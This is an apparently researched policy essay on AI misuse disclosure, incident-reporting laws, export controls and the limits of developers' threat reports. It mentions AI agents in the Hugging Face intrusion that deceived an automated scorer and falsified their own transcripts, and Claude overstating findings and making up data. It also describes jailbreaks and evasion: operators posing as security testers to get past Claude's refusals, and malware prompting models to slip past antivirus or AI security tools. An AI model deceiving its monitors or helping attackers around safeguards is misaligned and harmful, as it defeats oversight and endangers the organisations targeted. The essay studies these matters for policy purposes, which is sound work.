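Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a congressional committee in July that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), he named the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the office that makes such assessments. But Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the original and repaired safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true if CAISI tested the safeguards only after the order, or if officials were worried about something else. Outsiders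 would need to read the evaluation to find out.

Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and said that the law did not require them to. As a result, few people could have noticed a mistake before the order took effect.

The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The regulation Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence uses by specified countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered all foreign nationals.

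It isn't clear that using a chatbot counts as an export. Under US rules, showing controlled source code to a foreigner inside the country can count as exporting it, but a Fable user sees only the model's answers, not its code or weights. The Commerce Department could argue that a rival can use those answers to copy the model through distillation. Anthropic's own warnings about Chinese distillation campaigns would support that argument, so a developer's threat intelligence could help justify restrictions on the developer. On 23 June, a company called Legion Legaltech sued the government over the order.

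The government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations on 26 June. About 100 regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Fortune (2026) noted that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and DW reported that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively.

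Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also interrupts harmless programming work more often. The company promised to give the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks and misuse patterns quickly, and to share its threat intelligence reports before publishing them.

These commitments are voluntary, as is the framework in President Trump's executive order of 2 June, which lets developers give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. But developers may not feel free to refuse. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit their models.

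### Could a shared scale have prevented the dispute?

Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is. It is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft has four criteria, and a possible scoring of Amazon's jailbreak suggests how much room for disagreement would remain:

| Criterion | What it measures | How Amazon's jailbreak might score |
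|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | What the user can do that existing tools and weaker models don't allow | Low, if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack the same technique unlocks | Low, since Anthropic found that it exposed only routine defensive work |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack | Unclear, because the request was simple but the result was far from a finished attack |
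| Discoverability | How easily somebody else could find or learn the technique | Possibly high, if it only required asking the model to fix a codebase |

An official who worried most about how fast a technique could spread might still reach a more alarming conclusion than Anthropic did. But the two sides would know that they disagreed about the last two criteria, and each could test its view. For example, an official who thought the capability gain was high could name a task that the jailbroken Fable completed and GPT-5.5 did not.

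### Would a fusion centre help?

Hersman proposes a permanent AI Threat Fusion Center where companies and intelligence agencies could exchange secret information. It would have staff with security clearances, secure computers, and the authority to test frontier models against classified threats. She would start with biological weapons, because companies and governments already have better channels for sharing evidence about cyberattacks.

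The centre could have been useful in the five biology cases. Anthropic could have described the pattern of work at an institute, and analysts could have compared it with intelligence about that institute. Even a reply that the government had no evidence of a weapons programme would have helped Anthropic decide how hard to pursue the case.

It is less clear that the centre would have prevented the June withdrawal. That dispute concerned cyberattacks, which are not Hersman's first priority. She also wants firewalls to stop officials from using shared data for punitive regulation or law enforcement. If Amazon's report had reached the government through the centre, a strict firewall might have barred Commerce from using it to restrict Anthropic. Officials who believed a model was about to help attackers would probably not accept the firewall, and companies would share less if they expected officials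 to ignore it.

**Surveillance** is another concern. Hersman would exclude identifiable user logs but include high-risk prompts and outputs. People often identify themselves in what they type, as the Iranian propagandists did. A doctor describing an unusual infection in a small town could be just as easy to identify, even after the developer removed the account name.

Many of the people concerned would also be innocent, because most automated alerts are false. If a developer forwarded every flagged conversation, intelligence agencies would hold files on these people. The developer could reduce this risk by having a person review each case first and sending a description of the technique instead of the conversation. Analysts rarely need a user's exact words to learn that several accounts in one country are asking how to dry the same bacterium.

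Hersman cites the National Counterterrorism Center as a model for oversight and for protecting information about Americans. But such protections would do less for the many AI users outside the United States. An independent auditor could check how often the centre received personal information about users of any nationality and what analysts did with it.

**Company influence** is a harder problem, because Hersman wants companies to help govern the centre and suggests offering them liability relief and protection from export-control penalties to join. Developers would then help run a body whose assessments could affect the rules on their own products. They would also receive intelligence that smaller competitors and open-weight developers might not get.

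A company might send embarrassing evidence to the centre so that a regulator could not use it. Legislators could prevent this by protecting only the act of sharing. If a model helped cause a serious accident, the developer would still have to report the accident to the regulator, even if it had already told the centre. Companies could offer technical advice without voting on which threats to investigate.

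With those limits, a small centre for biological threats seems worth trying, since neither side can resolve such cases with its own evidence alone. There is much less reason to move routine cyber reports or ordinary fraud into a secret body, because the victims and their security companies need that information too.

### What must developers report by law?

California, New York and the European Union have all created reporting duties that don't depend on a developer's goodwill. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

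- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

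A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

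New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covers the same four kinds of incident but sets a shorter deadline (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

The EU AI Act covers a wider range of harm. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, adds specific deadlines.

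| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | The four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four kinds | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer establishes, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred | Without undue delay; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
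| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police | The same | No separate deadline in the code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

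The California figure comes from BillTrack50 and the New York figures from PolicyRisk, two services that summarise legislation. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.01% of that revenue, while the EU's maximum would be $300 million. The American fines are probably too small to persuade a company to report a problem if it expects to lose a major contract by doing so. Damage to its reputation might matter more if the public learned that it had concealed the problem.

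Smaller developers may face even less pressure. California's reporting duty applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, but an analysis for the California Legislature describes penalties only for large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* likewise describes New York's penalties as applying to large developers.

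New York's wording makes it harder for a developer to delay reporting by keeping an investigation open. Suppose engineers have strong evidence on Monday that a model caused somebody's death, but managers don't formally confirm it for three weeks. New York's 72 hours would start on Monday, but in California the managers could argue that they hadn't "discovered" the incident until they confirmed it. Both states let a developer correct its first report, which answers much of the Forum's objection to short deadlines.

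A deadline that starts with discovery can't make a developer notice an incident sooner, and slow discovery caused much of the delay in the Medicare case.

### Does misuse that was caught have to be reported?

Under the California and New York laws, developers mostly don't have to report misuse that they stop before it causes harm. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, and the fourth concerns a model deceiving its developer rather than a person misusing the model.

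Most of the misuse described so far would therefore not qualify. The missile engineers in Yemen test-fired a rocket, but Anthropic had no evidence of a working weapon or of anyone being hurt. The dating-app studio deceived at least 25,000 people, but even if the law counted its fraud as the model's own crime, the damage would have had to exceed $1 billion. The blocked grant application caused no known harm.

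Under these provisions, a developer wouldn't have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights to either state until it led to an injury, even if the thief had already removed the model's safeguards. The European code covers the theft of weights and allows five days to report it.

The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but no published account suggests deaths or damage near $1 billion. The fourth kind of incident might still apply if the research model was large enough to fall under the law, because the agents tried to deceive an automated scorer and falsified parts of their own transcripts. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking rather than deception, so the exception for tests may not apply. But OpenAI itself would have to judge whether the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe,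 and it had good reason to hope that the answer was no.

The Frontier Model Forum argues that voluntary channels are better for near misses, because a duty to report every worrying signal would make the serious cases hard to find. Sending a state office 100,000 false alerts a month would be useless.

However, an office that hears only about catastrophes will have little evidence to learn from before one happens. Suppose developers stop 200 serious attempts a year to get help with weapons of mass destruction, and one attempt in 1,000 ends in catastrophe. The office would receive about one report every five years, after people had died, while the developers would have 1,000 near misses to study in the same period. Those cases could show which safeguards were failing and whether attempts were becoming more common.

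Developers could instead report harm immediately and send a short summary of confirmed near misses every three months. California already has a similar requirement for large developers, who must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, by default every three months. This summary could include a break-in by a company's own test agents if the company assessed it as a catastrophic risk, but not attempts by customers, which don't involve internal use.

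The public will learn even less. Both states exempt incident reports from public-records requests, which protects trade secrets and victims but also makes it hard to check whether developers comply. California must publish anonymised information about the incidents it has reviewed. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first report as due on 1 January 2027. New York's first is due a year later. If these reports contain no incidents, readers won't be able to tell whether none occurred, none met the criteria, or someone failed to report them.

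### When should a developer call the police?

The 24-hour rule in California and New York applies only to critical safety incidents, so it wouldn't normally cover a conversation in which a user plans to shoot someone. Unless another law applies, the developer has to decide for itself whether to call the police.

In 2025, OpenAI's stated test for reporting a user to the police was whether the user posed an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. In June 2025, staff considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police about a user whose account OpenAI had banned over violent content, but the company decided that the user's conversations didn't meet the test. On 10 February 2026, that user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack.

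OpenAI later told the Canadian government that it had loosened its criteria. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before OpenAI will consider the danger imminent, and the company said it would have referred the account under the new rules. It also promised a direct contact for Canadian police. After the attack, it had discovered that the shooter had opened a second account, so it promised to get better at detecting banned users who return.

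The ban had only closed the shooter's first account. A referral to police might have done more, since officers can visit someone, speak to relatives and look for weapons. But it might also have changed nothing, because police had already visited the shooter's home over mental health concerns, and an eight-month-old report of disturbing chats might not have given them grounds to do more.

Looser criteria also have a cost, because very few people who write about violence go on to commit it. Suppose a developer bans 1,000 accounts a year for violent conversations, and two of their owners will attack somebody:

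| Criteria | People referred | Future attackers among them | Mistaken referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20 | 1 | 19 |
| Loose | 400 | 2 | 398 |

The looser criteria identify one more attacker but also produce 379 more mistaken referrals. Many people would accept that to prevent a school shooting. But a mistaken referral can bring armed officers to the home of a novelist, or of a frightened teenager who had told only a chatbot about violent thoughts. In a country where the police abuse their powers, it can lead to prison or worse. Other users may then stop telling chatbots about such thoughts, which removes a warning sign and a chance to direct them to help. Someone could also use a stolen account to send the police to its owner.

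A developer can avoid some of these mistakes by having trained people read the whole conversation and look for signs of preparation, such as buying a weapon or studying a building, not just violent language. It can direct a distressed user to a crisis service when there is no sign of a plan. If it calls the police, it can send the relevant passages instead of the user's whole history, and explain what it doesn't know, including whether the account holder wrote the messages.

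## Can outsiders rely on what developers publish about misuse?

Incident reports to California and New York are exempt from public-records requests, so most of what the public knows about misuse comes from what developers publish. These published accounts are fairly good evidence that a kind of misuse has happened, because a victim, partner company or former employee could expose an invented case. They are weaker evidence of how common the misuse is or how much of the work the model did, because the developer chooses the cases and holds most of the records.

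Developers also gain from publishing. Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem* calls the reports marketing, because businesses hesitate to adopt AI they don't trust, and a report shows them that the developer noticed an attack and stopped it. A story about a model that breaks into government networks also advertises the model's abilities. The reports can still be true, but these incentives are a reason to give more weight to admissions that make the product look bad.

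Each developer also sees misuse only on its own platform. Schneier (2025), in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, predicted that OpenAI's reports would offer only a "brief window", because threat actors would be running models on their own computers by the next year. Some now do, but the spies and criminals described in Anthropic's September 2026 report were still using Claude. If the most careful actors switch to running their own models first, developers' reports will increasingly describe less careful ones.

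### Why the number of cases can mislead

Anthropic's November 2025 report covered one group. Malpedia, a malware library run by the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, lists 37 group labels for the September 2026 report but leaves out GTG-20006 and GTG-50021. The increase is weak evidence that misuse grew, because the later report covered many months and seven kinds of harm.

Even two reports with the same scope are hard to compare. The number of published cases depends on how many operations there are, what share the developer catches, and what share of those it writes up. In this invented example, three different changes each triple the number of published cases:

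| What changes | Operations | Share caught | Share of those published | Published cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 10% | 25% | 5 |
| Misuse triples | 600 | 10% | 25% | 15 |
| Detection improves | 200 | 30% | 25% | 15 |
| A larger team writes up more cases | 200 | 10% | 75% | 15 |

If the developer also published how many operations it caught, readers could tell whether the last explanation was correct, because the number caught would then still be 20 instead of 60. To tell more misuse from better detection, they would also need an estimate of the share of operations caught. The developer could get a rough estimate by testing its monitoring with imitation operations.

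### The dispute over GTG-1002

The most criticised case involves GTG-1002, a group that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and judged with high confidence to be working for the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the attacks succeeded.

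The operators had built software that broke each attack into small tasks and gave them to copies of Claude Code. The copies used mostly open-source security tools to scan networks, test stolen passwords and search databases. To get past Claude's refusals, the operators claimed to work for a security firm that was testing defences. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find a flaw, write an attack and get inside, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

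Anthropic concluded that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In a shorter post with the same title, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. It called the operation the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention".

The evidence for the percentage was the speed, volume and pattern of the requests. At the peak, Claude received thousands of requests, often several per second, which is faster than a person can type, so software must have been sending them. But speed doesn't show how much each request contributed, and an ordinary network scanner also performs thousands of actions without a person's help. Anthropic's post originally claimed "thousands of requests per second". The company openly corrected this a day later, but outsiders had no request logs they could have used to catch the mistake.

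The percentage also leaves out the work of building the framework. Anthropic's Jacob Klein called this the hardest part of the system and "human intensive" in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said the operation was not "fully automatic or fully agentic", though he thought it would have taken a team of about ten without AI. CyberScoop counted at least four steps in Anthropic's diagram where a person checked Claude's output.

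Anthropic's percentage and CyberScoop's headline could both be right, because people's share of the work depends on whether it includes building the framework. If an attack takes 100 hours, of which the AI does 90, people do 10% of the work on the attack itself. If they also spent 200 hours building the framework beforehand, they did 210 of the 300 hours, or 70%. If they reuse the framework for ten such attacks, their share falls to 25%.

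Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attacks. But she objected that readers still didn't know which tasks AI had sped up compared with standard tools, how often people had stepped in, or how reliable the output was. Anthropic had acknowledged that Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, such as passwords that didn't work, but it gave no error rate.

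Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, suggested that these errors might explain why so few of the attacks succeeded. They might, but a handful of successes against thirty large companies and agencies could also be a good result for the attackers, and nobody has published a success rate for human hackers against the same targets to compare this with.

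Critics, including Murray, also complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, so other organisations could not look for the same attackers. The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote that the report contained nothing defenders could act on, and that existing products already detected the techniques it described.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. Private sharing helps those organisations, but it doesn't help a small chemical company without an agreement or give independent researchers anything to check. Indicators based on the tools would have been of limited use because legitimate security testers use the same ones, but the attackers' network addresses would have been more useful.

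Anthropic didn't explain in its report why it blamed China. Klein later told CyberScoop that the infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and that the targets matched the likely aims of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said he couldn't reveal all the evidence.

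Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose developer was likely to notice them, and suggested that the hackers wanted attention. Their choice looks less odd given later cases in which Chinese police and a suspected Russian espionage group also used Claude. Some state actors apparently accept the risk of being caught to get a better model.

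Outside confirmation of the GTG-1002 campaign is hard to find, and Anthropic named no victims who could provide it. However, it has become much easier to believe that such an attack is possible. In July 2026, Hugging Face's own logs recorded an intrusion by AI agents that nobody was directing. Those agents ran on newer models, so the logs don't show what Claude did in September 2025. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that anyone can now download frameworks, such as PentAGI, that reproduce much of GTG-1002's software. An attacker today could therefore skip much of the human work the critics emphasised.

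### Google's AI malware

A week before the GTG-1002 report, Google published an analysis of five malicious programs and announced "a new operational phase of AI abuse". Outsiders could examine some of the programs, so they could test Google's claims in a way they couldn't test Anthropic's.

| Program | How it involved AI | Status according to Google |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL | Asked a Qwen model for commands to collect documents and system information | Seen in operations |
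| QUIETVAULT | Used AI tools installed on the victim's computer to search for more passwords and keys | Seen in operations |
| FRUITSHELL | Contained text meant to get past AI-powered security systems | Seen in operations |
| PROMPTFLUX | Asked Gemini to rewrite its code so that antivirus software wouldn't recognise it | Experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | Asked a model to write scripts that find, steal and encrypt files | Experimental |

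Press coverage made the findings sound more dramatic, as in SiliconANGLE's *Google warns that a new era of self-evolving, AI-driven malware has begun* (2025). PROMPTFLUX best fits this description, but its author had disabled the self-updating function in one version, and Google found that the program couldn't yet compromise a victim's device. PROMPTLOCK was a research prototype that the security firm ESET had at first mistaken for an active threat, according to NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*. Only PROMPTSTEAL and QUIETVAULT had used a model while running in real operations.

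Security specialists doubted that the programs worked well. Tony Gee told Assured Intelligence (2025) that "PromptFlux doesn't work" because Gemini lacks the knowledge to evade antivirus software. Martin Kraemer of the security company KnowBe4 expected PROMPTLOCK and QUIETVAULT to have little or no impact on defenders for the time being. More than a third of leading scanners detected PROMPTLOCK and more than half detected QUIETVAULT, but companies that use the other scanners have less reason to be reassured.

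PROMPTSTEAL is the best evidence for Google's claim. APT28, a Russian state group, used this malware against Ukraine, and Ukraine's computer emergency response team had reported the same program under the name LAMEHUG. Google also published two of the prompts the malware sent, so readers could see what the model contributed. It supplied a short list of Windows commands that a competent programmer could have written into the malware directly.

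Google was therefore more cautious in its table than in its announcement. In February 2026, it described the recent activity in terms of productivity gains, "early indicators" and proofs of concept. But the warning that weak samples might improve, which ITPro's *Google says you shouldn't worry about AI malware* also reported, was reasonable. PROMPTFLUX, for example, always called the newest stable version of the Gemini model it used, so its results might improve without any change to its code.

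### Did Anthropic's next report answer the critics?

Anthropic's September 2026 report addresses some of the complaints about GTG-1002. It includes indicators for several of the cyber cases, such as network addresses and Telegram groups, and names the malware that GTG-20006 used. But it lists no indicators for GTG-10007, the Chinese students whose automated attacks most resemble those of GTG-1002.

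Other organisations' findings now support some of the cases, including Microsoft's account of the hotel Wi-Fi attacks. In another case, Anthropic banned an account that someone was using to build a system to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf, and linked the account to a surveillance company called S2T. The journalism network Forbidden Stories had described a similar S2T product in 2023, using a brochure found among leaked Colombian military files. The brochure is independent evidence of what S2T sells, but it doesn't prove that S2T controlled the account.

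Outsiders can check claims about propaganda more easily than claims about hacking because propaganda leaves public traces. Anthropic linked to an archived post by the Russian outlet Sputnik Africa that matched Claude's output word for word. It also reported that a network of fake news sites had published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. Anyone can look at the posts and articles, though only Anthropic can show that Claude wrote them. Anthropic refers to the hacking victims by descriptions such as "an airline", so outsiders can't ask them what happened.

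Anthropic is also more open about what it doesn't know. For example, a Turkish company's dashboard recorded millions of views and likes for a Malaysian official, but Anthropic warned that it couldn't verify the figures, which came from the company's own tools.

Claims about AI autonomy remain hard to check. Anthropic wrote that AI agents "performed nearly all of the work" when suspected ShinyHunters affiliates copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens in about 34 hours, but it didn't explain how it measured this. Easterly's questions about GTG-1002 therefore apply here too.

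### Reasons to publish less than everything

Forrester argues that security teams would be foolish to dismiss incomplete reports as hype, because only the AI companies can see this kind of misuse. A hospital that learns from a report that stolen passwords now lead to a full break-in within hours can replace exposed passwords faster, even if it doesn't know whether AI did 60% or 90% of the attack. Publication also puts pressure on other developers to disclose what they find.

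Anthropic withheld the names, institutions, countries and pathogens in its biology cases to avoid exposing scientists who may not have meant any harm, according to Hindustan Times' *Bioweapons research, election meddling and a Yemen-based missile cell*. This was the right decision because Anthropic couldn't be certain what the research was for, but it prevents other biologists from judging how dangerous the work was.

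Other details could help attackers. Someone who sees their network address published will know to move to another server, and a prompt that got past a model's safeguards may work again. These are good reasons to delay publication or to share the details only with defenders. They don't justify withholding how often Claude made mistakes or how often a person had to correct it, because those figures would be of little use to an attacker.

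### What would let outsiders check more?

Totals would be the most useful addition to what developers publish. A developer could report that in six months it confirmed 300 cyber operations, that AI agents ran commands against victims in 60 of them, and that it chose eight for publication because they were new. Readers would then know that the dramatic cases came from a fifth of the total. Anthropic's 30-day search for biology research came closest to this, but it did not include a count of the worrying efforts.

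Totals from different companies are comparable only if they count the same things. Anthropic can use one label for a single person or for several separate offices, so another company might count the same activity as three operations. Companies also need a shared definition of "autonomous". In September 2026, Google had not seen fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets, while Anthropic described agents that attacked several victims for hours or days with minimal human input. The companies may have seen different attacks, or Google may not count an attack as fully autonomous if a person picks the target. Both could report who chose the target, how many steps a person approved, and how long the software took to build.

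Anthropic already attaches confidence levels to many of its attributions, but it could define each level as a probability range, so that "high" meant at least 90%, for example. It could also record which attributions later evidence confirmed or contradicted. If only 70% of its high-confidence attributions held up, readers would know to trust the next one less.

Outside auditors could check how representative the published cases are without revealing the rest. Suppose an auditor reads a random 50 of the 300 confirmed operations and finds that agents ran commands in ten of them. The true share is probably between 11% and 33%, which fits the developer's figure of 20%. If the developer had claimed 60%, the auditor would know something was wrong.

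An audit of confirmed cases can't reveal operations that the developer missed. The auditor would also need to read private conversations, or carefully redacted versions of them, and be free to publish an unwelcome result without the developer's approval. METR needed that approval when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol.
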